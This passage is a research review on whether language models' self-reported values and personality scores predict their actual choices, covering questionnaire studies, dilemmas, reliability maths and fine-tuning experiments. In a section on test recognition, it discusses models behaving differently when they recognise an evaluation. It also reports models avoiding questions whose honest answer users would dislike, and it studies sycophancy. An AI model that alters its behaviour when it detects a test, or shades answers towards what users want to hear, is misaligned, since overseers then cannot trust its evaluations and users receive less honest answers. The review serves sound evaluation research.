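The model's stated values conflicted with its choices in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%. The F1 of .564 is much lower than the 84.5% agreement because Shen and colleagues coded "disagree" as the target answer. F1 therefore leaves out the cases in which the model both endorsed a value and chose the matching action, which number about 5,500 when calculated from the two figures. However, answers that lean so heavily towards "agree" would match about 71% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly .47, so the model's stated values and choices were clearly related, though there was a real gap between them.

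Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked at preferences about morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity rather than at a set of basic values. They wrote 23 general questions, paraphrased each one ten times, and compared the answers with choices in specific situations. Their simplest measure is the change in how often a model followed a principle:

$$D = \left|P(\text{principle} \mid \text{situation}) - P(\text{principle})\right|$$

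The difference between the two formats averaged .371 for GPT-4.1 and .355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from .061 on a moral question to 1.000 on a question about risk, where the model followed a principle every time in one format and never in the other.

Many of these changes need not be contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and must say which of two women he likes. Peter could prefer the richer woman even if most people care more about looks. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles. In the matching situation, the model must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", so it can't give a neutral answer.

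People's results on the same test help show whether a gap between a model's stated values and its choices is unusually large. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans the 40-item PVQ, followed by questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each written to express a different value. PVQ scores correlated with how often respondents chose each value's actions at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on only ten values, but they give little sign that models are much less consistent than people.

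The models' choices were suspiciously similar. How often they chose each of the ten values correlated at .99 or higher between every pair of models, and their average profile correlated at .99 with the human average. Some options may have been better than others, which is a simpler explanation than models from American and Chinese developers sharing the same priorities. For example, an action written to express power may be bad advice about a family quarrel, so hardly anyone chooses it. If so, the ranking of values inferred from these choices depends as much on the quality of the options as on the respondent's values.

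### When models may decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated Chiu and colleagues' comparison with 24 models and tested whether the result depends on forcing a choice. In some conditions, the models could also answer that both options were equal or that it depends. The researchers tried three combinations:

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
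|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the questions about stated values raised the correlation from about .2 to about .7. A likely reason is that a neutral option keeps negligible preferences out of the ranking. If the forced-choice condition used Chiu and colleagues' original wording, some of the improvement may also come from the new questions, which asked more explicitly about values in conflict.

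This seriously challenges the conclusion that models' stated values have little to do with their choices. At least for some models, much of the gap seems to come from making them rank values they don't clearly distinguish. More capable models also tended to have higher correlations in this mixed condition ($\rho = .58$ across 16 models), although a Pearson correlation on the same data was not significant.

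The drop in the third condition is harder to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues left all neutral answers out of the rankings. With 16 values and five wordings, each value appears in 150 stated comparisons. The share of neutral answers to the stated questions ranged from 48.2% to 100%. At 48.2%, about 78 comparisons per value remain on average, but at 99% only one or two do. Some models were also neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. A correlation between two rankings based on so few choices will often be near zero or negative by chance, even if the underlying priorities agree.

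Leaving out neutral answers can also reverse the order of two values. Here is an invented example with 150 comparisons for each:

| Value | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win rate without neutral answers | Win rate with neutral answers as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 0 | 148 | 1.00 | .51 |
| Truthfulness | 80 | 20 | 50 | .80 | .70 |

If neutral answers are excluded, privacy ranks above truthfulness based on two comparisons. If a neutral answer counts as half a win for each value, truthfulness ranks higher. Mahajan and colleagues object that keeping neutral answers produces many ties, which make a rank correlation hard to use. But if a model treats two values as equal in nearly every comparison, a tie is the right result. Researchers could calculate the ranking both ways.

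Mahajan and colleagues then tried to bring each model's choices closer to its stated ranking of the 16 values. Before every dilemma, they gave the model that ranking in a system prompt, with an instruction to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. The choices of a few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, came somewhat closer to their stated rankings. Those of many others, including all the Claude models, moved further away.

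These models could probably link actions to values. In Huang and colleagues' study, four models told to pick the action that best fitted a named value were right 88.7% of the time. Applying a strict order of 16 values is much harder, because the model has to identify every value for both actions and then ignore all but the highest. It may also identify different values from the ones Claude 3.5 Sonnet attached to the actions. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which Mahajan and colleagues cite, found that this kind of prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

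### More than one ranking in the same model

Measures of stated values and of concrete choices both assume that a model has a single ranking, with some random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption by having seven open models repeatedly compare jokes, people in traffic dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking fits all three results, whatever the amount of independent noise.

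In nearly all combinations of model and task, cycles of this kind were more common than a single noisy ranking could produce. They remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options constant. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles in the largest models they tested, so the problem may be worse in small models or in closer comparisons.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the model's answers come from a mixture of several rankings. Leaving out a term for random answers, their formula is

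$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{ik}-u_{jk})}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ranking $k$, and $u_{ik}$ is the score of option $i$ in that ranking. Suppose a model uses each of these three orders a third of the time:

- privacy, care, freedom
- care, freedom, privacy
- freedom, privacy, care

Privacy then beats care in two thirds of trials, care beats freedom in two thirds, and freedom beats privacy in two thirds, so each value has an overall win rate of .50. A researcher would conclude that the model is indifferent between the three values, even though it follows a definite order in every answer.

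The mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for traffic dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings in the traffic dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figure is doubtful because the formula allowed at most five rankings and recovered known rankings less well from simulated data with five. Several rankings also don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 for city populations, where the inconsistency can only come from factual confusion.

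The correlation between stated and revealed rankings could be low because a model uses the same few rankings for abstract questions and dilemmas, but in different proportions. To test this, researchers would have to repeat each comparison many times and examine the results for each pair of values separately, because the overall ranking hides them.

### Ratings, conflict choices and spontaneous answers

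Abstract questions and dilemmas differ in both content and format, so either could explain a gap between a model's answers to them. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) kept the situations the same and changed the task. It used 5,144 situations from four existing collections, including Value Portrait and Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, and tested 35 model configurations. Each model rated every possible response separately, chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options.

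In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about support and financial advice. When the model had to choose between replies, a different reply won all eight comparisons it appeared in. The model's own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

The ratings predicted the choices to some extent. The typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties in the ratings as half a match, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 17 of the 35 combinations produced enough usable answers for this test. The other 18 are missing results and shouldn't count as evidence of inconsistency. Of the 17, 10 passed all the checks on sample size, significance and consistency across the four collections.

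Chetvergov and colleagues also used automatic scoring to turn each set of answers into a profile of Schwartz's ten values. These are the median rank correlations between the profiles:

| Comparison | Median $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| Ratings and conflict choices | .73 |
| Conflict choices and spontaneous answers | .50 |
| Ratings and spontaneous answers | .43 |

The first correlation has an advantage because the ratings and choices concern the same ready-made responses and so share the same value labels. The other two depend heavily on which scoring program is used. One program found no value in almost half of the spontaneous answers, while another found several in nearly every answer. No model had enough scored answers in all four collections to meet the study's standard for claiming a shared profile. The 40-item PVQ did far worse, correlating at only .037 with the spontaneous answers across 14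 models.

The clearest result came from a further test, in which the models chose between their own earlier answer and the ready-made responses. A comparison scored +1 if a model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the other response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was .79, and all 17 models with enough data preferred their own answers. Chetvergov and colleagues reasonably treat this as continuity in the models' behaviour, but it needn't involve values. A model could choose its own answer for its style or because it is more complete than a one-line option.

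Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared the 40-item PVQ with open answers to questions in which two opposing Schwartz values conflict. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value. After centring, several values shifted in the same direction in most of the ten models:

| Value | Average change from PVQ to conflicts | Models that changed in this direction |
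|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +.78 | 10 |
| Self-direction | +.65 | 8 |
| Benevolence | +.64 | 10 |
| Power | −.38 | 9 |
| Universalism | −.53 | 8 |
| Conformity | −.99 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities. Some of it may be a side effect of the method. A balanced answer to a dilemma about tradition will usually acknowledge tradition, even if the model rates it low on the PVQ. This would raise low-rated values and lower high-rated ones. Huang and colleagues found that models rate tradition low and universalism high on the PVQ, so the changes in these two values fit this explanation. The rise in benevolence and the fall in power do not fit it, because benevolence was already high and power low.

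### Hypothetical choices and choices carried out

A multiple-choice dilemma shares most features with a questionnaire item. The model chooses from a fixed list, the order of the options can affect the result, and the answer has no consequences. Dilemmas are also as easy to influence as questionnaires. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to support one side of a conflict or the other, the scores moved in the requested direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The added detail still makes a dilemma more useful than an abstract question, just as people's intentions in a specific situation predict their actions better than broad traits do. But when a dilemma asks what the model would do as the AI system in charge of a hospital, the answer is a statement about the model's behaviour, and that statement might be wrong.

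Whether printing an answer letter counts as behaviour depends on how people use the model. If a company uses a model to sort complaints into "investigate" and "dismiss", printing one of the two labels is the whole task. A reply to someone asking for advice is also an action, since the person may follow it. For these uses, a test that closely resembles the real task measures behaviour directly. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do with access to a company's files.

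Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that Gu and colleagues' "revealed" preferences were hypothetical for this reason. In their own study, each of 20 models chose a task on the first line of its reply and then had to do it. The researchers randomised the order of the options and adjusted the scores to remove each model's bias towards options in particular positions. The study measured preferences about tasks, not values, but its design could be adapted to values.

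In the first experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The comparison controlled for output length, so a general preference for short replies doesn't explain the difference.

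In the second, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred questions designed to produce the kind of text they write when given a free choice of topic. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. Having such an answer lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time. In the third, models chose between work tasks from different industries and generally preferred professional and technical work to real estate. The researchers cut these replies off after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this would happen.

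These choices had real effects on what a user would receive, such as 40 converted temperatures instead of 80. It is less clear that the model gave anything up by making them. People who have to do the work they choose spend time and effort on it, so they have a reason to choose carefully. Wang and colleagues argue that the task itself is what is at stake for a model, but nobody has shown that a longer output is a burden to it. The model also makes its choice on the first line, before doing any of the work, so the only difference from a hypothetical question at that point is that the model has been told the work will follow.

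A simple control would be to give the same models the same pairs of tasks and ask only which one they would choose. If the answers matched, hypothetical choices would be good enough for tasks like these, and much easier to collect. If they differed, the difference would show how much having to do the work matters. A test of values would need choices with consequences beyond the amount of text the model has to write. For example, a model could work in a simulated office where finishing a report on time requires opening a colleague's private messages, with a prompt that doesn't ask about privacy. In Slama and colleagues' tool-using tasks, even a clear stated ranking had no detectable effect.

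## Checking questionnaire scores against behaviour

To check a value score against behaviour, researchers need a criterion, which is a separate measure of what the model does. A poor criterion can make a questionnaire look more or less useful than it is, so choosing the criterion takes as much care as choosing the questionnaire items.

### Choosing a behavioural criterion

A questionnaire score for a broad value should be checked against a broad range of behaviour. For benevolence, this could be the model's replies to fifty varied requests in which helping someone has a drawback. The measure of behaviour shouldn't repeat the questionnaire in other words, as the donation question in Slama and colleagues' study nearly did. It should also depend more on the model's priorities than on its skill. A model that gives a carer bad advice because it misread the request hasn't shown that it puts little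 weight on care.

The model should fill in the questionnaire and do the task in separate conversations, so that its ratings can't influence what it does.

The criterion must also be reliable. To check this, a researcher can randomly split the fifty requests in half, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If this correlation is $h$, the reliability of the full set is $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of .25 gives a reliability of .40.

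An unreliable criterion can hide a real relationship, just as an unreliable questionnaire can. If the questionnaire has reliability $r_{xx}$ and the behavioural score has reliability $r_{yy}$, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Suppose the questionnaire's reliability is .90, the behaviour measure's is .40, and the true correlation is .60. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is also .60, so the expected observed correlation is only .60 × .60 = .36. Even a perfect true correlation would be expected to appear as .60. Measuring behaviour with four times as many requests would raise its reliability to about .73 and the expected correlation from .36 to about .49.

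Researchers can also correct an observed correlation by dividing it by its ceiling. The division magnifies sampling error too, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. With 25 models, neither an observed correlation of .36 nor the corrected value of .60 is clearly different from zero.

### Low scores and biased behaviour

Unreliability pulls correlations towards zero, but it doesn't systematically make them negative. This matters for interpreting the results of *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 models three tests written for people and paired each test with an ordinary task. Two of the tests measure prejudice and the third measures moral foundations, so none covers Schwartz's values.

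| Test | What the items ask | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Agreement with hostile or protective claims about women | Gender stereotypes in reference letters for men and women |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Beliefs about why Black Americans are worse off | Whether white users get suggestions of better-off neighbourhoods than Black users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Importance of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Whether advice on dilemmas supports each foundation |

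The tests themselves did reasonably well in some respects. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as people. Reversing the answer options reduced consistency more, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. Scores on different tests correlated much as they do in people. For example, the correlation was .47 between sexism and racism, and −.37 between fairness and hostile sexism.

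Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, Jung and colleagues found only weak positive or negative correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models with low prejudice scores tended to show more bias in their letters and housing suggestions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters that praised women for their warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but treat Black and white users more differently.

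With only 16 models, some of the weaker negative results could be due to chance. Some of the tasks also match the tests only loosely. For example, a model could call women warm because the letters it trained on did so, without tending to agree that women seek control over men. But the advice task is fairly close to what the moral questionnaire covers, and its results were also poor, so loose matching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

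### Models that recognise a test

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. A more general objection is that models behave differently when they recognise a test. An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter raises this objection to tests of how models treat animal welfare. It distinguishes tests of what a model can do, where recognising the test doesn't improve the score, from tests of what a model tends to do, where it could. For example, a model might change its answer to a question if it knew the question tested honesty, but knowing that a physics problem is a test wouldn't help the model solve it.

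The essay's main example is a traveller who asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. The question doesn't mention animal welfare, but when it was given to a DeepSeek model, the model's reasoning began with the statement that the user probably wanted help with an ethical choice. According to the essay, most texts comparing the two options come from animal advocates. A model could therefore produce the expected answer by continuing a familiar pattern, without recognising that it was being tested.

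A model that recognises the topic will probably also recognise it when a real traveller asks, so its answer may still be a good guide to what travellers will read. But if the model answers differently because it recognises a test, its score shows only how it behaves in tests.

The essay also reports that six models' scores on an animal welfare benchmark rose with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. It offers this as weak evidence that the benchmark partly measures skill at guessing what an examiner wants. The evidence is very weak, because a correlation across only six models must reach about .81 to be significant at the 5% level, and newer models may have improved on both tests for unrelated reasons. The claim that all such tests end up measuring this skill goes well beyond the evidence.

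Still, a model may recognise a behavioural test as well as a questionnaire. If it recognises only the questionnaire, its score may look better than its behaviour, and if it recognises both, the two may agree because the model knows it is being tested. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter recommends long conversations and realistic tasks in which the ethical question is hard to spot. For example, the elephants could come up between a hotel booking and a train timetable while the model helps plan a two-week trip. Researchers could then compare the model's advice with its answer to the same question asked on its own.

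### Whether human questionnaires are to blame

The gap may also exist because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people, whose traits may not describe how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about what models do, though not about values. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

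Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and kept 100 items in five groups:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
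- **Boldness:** giving original, confident and opinionated answers
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every group of items. Choosing items that correlate with each other raises alpha, but it was about as high in the half of the runs not used to choose them. Both halves used the same models, so this shows that those models' answers were repeatable, but not that other models would produce the same groups.

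For the criterion, the models replied to 20 ordinary requests five times each, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these, and three language models rated all of them, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Group | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
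|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | .44 |

The average correlation between the questionnaire and people's ratings was only .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Poor reliability doesn't explain this. For guardedness, reliability would have allowed a correlation of up to about $\sqrt{.62} \approx .79$, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored far below the average model for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

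Verbosity is a partial exception. Its ceiling was $\sqrt{.31} \approx .56$, so a correlation of .40 is roughly 71% of the most Contreras could have expected. But the interval for this result runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words in the replies (.12), and correlated more strongly with how often a model made unrequested offers of help (.35).

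The evidence is stronger for the average than for any single group. People rated only about 12 replies per model, and the interval for boldness runs from −.33 to .47. The reliability figures may also be too high. Contreras estimated them by randomly splitting each model's ratings into two halves. If two people's ratings of the same reply fell into different halves, the halves would agree partly because they shared that reply.

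On responsiveness, questionnaire scores correlated much more strongly with the model judges' ratings than with people's. People's ratings were noisier because they covered fewer replies, but correcting for unreliability raises their correlation with the questionnaire only from .18 to .26. The difference between the judges' and people's correlations was just significant (p = .04), without a correction for testing several groups. Models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate other models. The length and formatting of the replies didn't explain the questionnaire's agreement with the model judges. Studies that use one language model to score the values in another's replies should therefore check a sample of the scores against human ratings.

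The gap remained when the items described things that models do, so human questionnaires can't easily be the whole explanation. These results don't show that human questionnaires suit models, and they leave open whether the problem lies in rating scales. Contreras wrote short scenarios with four possible responses to measure the same tendencies, and the models' order on these was unrelated to their order on the rating items (average correlation −.07). The rating items also asked about general tendencies, so they were still much broader than a question about what a model will do in a particular task.

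### Items about a specific act

Pengrui Han and others, including Kocielnik, found in *The Personality Illusion* that models gave coherent answers to personality questionnaires, but these answers mostly failed to predict the models' choices in behavioural tasks. The study measured broad traits and ran the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, and either choice could have caused the failure. In a follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether more specific items would predict behaviour better.

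The follow-up varied both, using 11 models and four tasks, none of which measured values. In a card game, models decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of a penalty. In a sycophancy task, they answered a moral dilemma, read a conflicting opinion and answered again. An honesty task tested how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy and whether they adjusted that confidence on review. The last task measured implicit bias through the words the models associated with social groups.

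The specific items came from the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's intention to do it, their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The table shows the score that did best on each task, and how well the self-reports and the behaviour each matched between the two set-ups.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
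|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Within one conversation, all the specific scores for the first three tasks correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, about as strongly as people's intentions correlate with their actions. Scores on the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at .07 at most.

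The average of .40 excludes the implicit bias task, in which models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased made more stereotyped associations. Including that task lowers the average to .25. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a reversal because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. But a developer who relied on the models' stated intentions would have wrongly concluded that models with stronger intentions to be unbiased made fewer stereotyped associations.

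In separate conversations, the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour mostly remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation over all the tasks. The correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from .72 to −.14.

### Earlier answers and shared causes

A simple model explains why separating the conversations matters. Suppose some underlying tendency $T$ affects both the self-report $S$ and the behaviour $B$. In a single conversation, the self-report can also affect the behaviour directly, because the model reads it before acting. With all three variables on a standard scale,

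$$S = aT + e_S, \qquad B = bT + cS + e_B$$

where $e_S$ and $e_B$ are independent noise. The expected correlations are

$$r_{\text{same}} = ab + c, \qquad r_{\text{separate}} = ab$$

Here $ab$ is the part due to the shared cause and $c$ is the part due to priming, the influence of what the model has just read or written. On this reading, priming accounts for about .14 of the .67 for honesty and all of the link for sycophancy. The last two columns of the previous table support this. Models described their sycophancy fairly consistently in the two set-ups, but how sycophantically they behaved in one was not consistently related to how they behaved in the other.

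Priming could make a model's questionnaire answers match its later behaviour even if the model isn't acting on those answers. Each questionnaire came in two versions that described opposite policies, which for sycophancy were relying on independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. Reading several statements about independent judgement could make a model both endorse that policy and stick to its first answer. Twenty items about caring for others in a value questionnaire might similarly affect the next reply.

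Self-report and behaviour may also share a cause that isn't a stable value. Each pair of separate conversations used the same temperature, random seed and system prompt, so a system prompt that encouraged caution could have changed both. The 54 runs per model were also variations on a few settings and two questionnaire versions, so they provide less information than 54 independent respondents would.

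This design can also miss tendencies that never change. If a model always stands by its answers and always says that it will, neither measure varies, so the two can't correlate. The collapse in correlation for sycophancy means that shifts in self-report didn't come with shifts in behaviour, but some models may still have described themselves accurately. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences in self-report between models did correlate with differences in behaviour. This seems to conflict with Contreras's results, but the two studies measured different behaviours, and one tested only 11 models.

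Giving each model a persona made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't produce a link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lacked one. For honesty, the correlation fell from .53 to .38.

A value study could adopt the more specific items. For example, a researcher could ask the model whether it would check on a user who mentions a sick parent while asking about a spreadsheet, rather than whether caring for others is important. The researcher could then count how often the model does this in separate conversations.

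### Short answers and long responses

Most of these criteria are choices or ratings, but people often use models to write. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared values in short and long answers from the base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action had several values attached, so the researchers scored the values with TrueSkill, a method for rating individual players from the results of team games.

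For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values they preferred. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. A value's score was

$$w_v = -\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_r \frac{p_{v,r}}{k}$$

where $n_v$ is the number of responses that mention value $v$, $p_{v,r}$ is the position of the first argument to mention it in response $r$, and $k$ is the number of arguments. If privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one response and in the sixth in another, its score is −.40.

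The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Tuning improved the agreement somewhat, but less for Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. Even among the long answers, rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with rankings from five. Agreement was usually lower still when the models wrote about more general social questions, such as crime and automation.

Some of this mismatch must come from noise. Nair and Wang ranked 301 values, including near-duplicates such as respect for boundaries and respect for personal space. OLMo 7B's long answers also gave inconsistent rankings when the researchers sampled them again, so those rankings couldn't have agreed well with anything else.

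The order of arguments is also a questionable measure of what a model values. The prompt told the models to put their preferred values first, which makes the task closer to another self-report than to ordinary writing. Ranking values by how detailed their arguments were could reverse the order, since arguments for values that a model ranked lower in its short answers tended to be more specific, sometimes because the model added counterarguments.

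### Predicting behaviour from other behaviour

Researchers can also measure a model's values from a sample of its ordinary replies. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher who signs as Tim used 43,960 chat questions from an earlier study, *Stress testing model specs*. Each question gives a model a chance to express two of 3,302 values, and another model scores how strongly the reply expresses each. Tim used these scores to rank each model's values with the same kind of formula that is used for pairwise choices.

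He fitted the ranking to 90% of the questions and used it to predict which value would win in the remaining 10%. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Tim then tried 20 pairs of values in longer conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic. The rankings usually predicted the stronger value, especially when the gap between two values was large. Grok-4's gap between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" was 7.10, which implies that dramatic craft should win about 99.9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 1.73, which implies about 85%. Tim had chosen pairs with clear preferences, so a random selection would probably be harder to predict.

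The rankings were of little use for predicting refusals. Tim wrote ten borderline requests and reworded them to appeal to values that each model ranked highly, but this generally made no difference to whether the model refused. Some of the rewording was weak, though. In a request for insulting generalisations about women drivers, the appeal to academic excellence was only that the user had just done well in a calculus exam, which has little to do with the request.

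None of this work used a questionnaire, but the results suggest a standard for judging one. A questionnaire should predict behaviour at least as well as a few dozen ordinary replies do, unless it has some other advantage, such as a much lower cost.

### Training on questionnaire answers

The evidence so far comes from comparing scores that researchers didn't try to change. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (an earlier version was called *Survey-to-Behavior*), Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) changed the scores and checked whether behaviour changed too. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and turned them into about 16,000 questions with ratings from 1 to 6. For each value, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to give statements about that value a rating of 1 and to keep its original ratings for the rest. They also fine-tuned a control copy on the original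 ratings for all the statements.

On new statements, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average in the three models tested, while ratings for other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points. The researchers then used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. GPT-4o labelled each post with its main value and the verdict that someone strongly or weakly committed to that value would give. Two people checked the labels for 290 posts and found most of them reasonable.

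The outcome measure compares the probabilities of the three possible verdicts in the trained and control copies:

$$G = \sum_i w_i\left(p_i^{\text{trained}} - p_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the verdict expected from a weak commitment, −1 for the one expected from a strong commitment and .5 for the remaining verdict. Moving ten percentage points from the "strong" to the "weak" verdict therefore gives a gain of 20 points. These are the gains after training a model to rate each value low:

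| Value | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

For five of the seven values, all three models' verdicts moved in the expected direction. The average change was moderate at most, since Qwen3's 18.5 equals a shift of about nine percentage points from one verdict to its opposite. Training the models to rate a value 6 had weaker effects, perhaps because they already gave mostly high ratings.

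Conformity failed in all three models even though its ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues noticed that its statements mostly described following rules and showing restraint, while statements for other values more often described actions. When they rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions, the gains became positive, at 2.0 to 3.6 points. Making the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism less active reduced the gains in every model. For universalism in Qwen3, a gain of 14.6 points became a loss of 11.8. Concrete actions therefore seem to help here, as they did in the questionnaires about specific acts.

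The researchers also tested two of the values in text-based adventure games. Models trained to rate achievement low scored fewer points in all three cases, as one would expect in games that reward reaching goals. Training models to rate power low had mixed effects.

The control copy rules out changes that come from training on these questions in general, but not a side effect of learning to print 1 for a whole class of statements. A stricter test would be whether a copy trained to rate tradition low also changes its verdicts on posts about security.

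Even a clean training effect wouldn't show that an untrained model's ratings predict its behaviour. Here are two invented models before and after training them to rate security 1:

| Model | Original rating | Cautious verdicts before training | Cautious verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40% | 30% |
| B | 4 | 60% | 50% |

Training makes both models ten percentage points less cautious, so the intervention works. But the original ratings wrongly rank A as the more cautious model. The training changes something that affects both ratings and verdicts, while the differences between the models before this training may come from something else, such as response bias or how their developers trained them to describe themselves.

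Ratings could also predict verdicts well because both reflect a model's earlier training, even if changing the ratings alone had no effect. To test this, researchers would have to compare the ratings and verdicts of many models before any further training. The three models in this study are too few, and they already rated most of the values fairly high.
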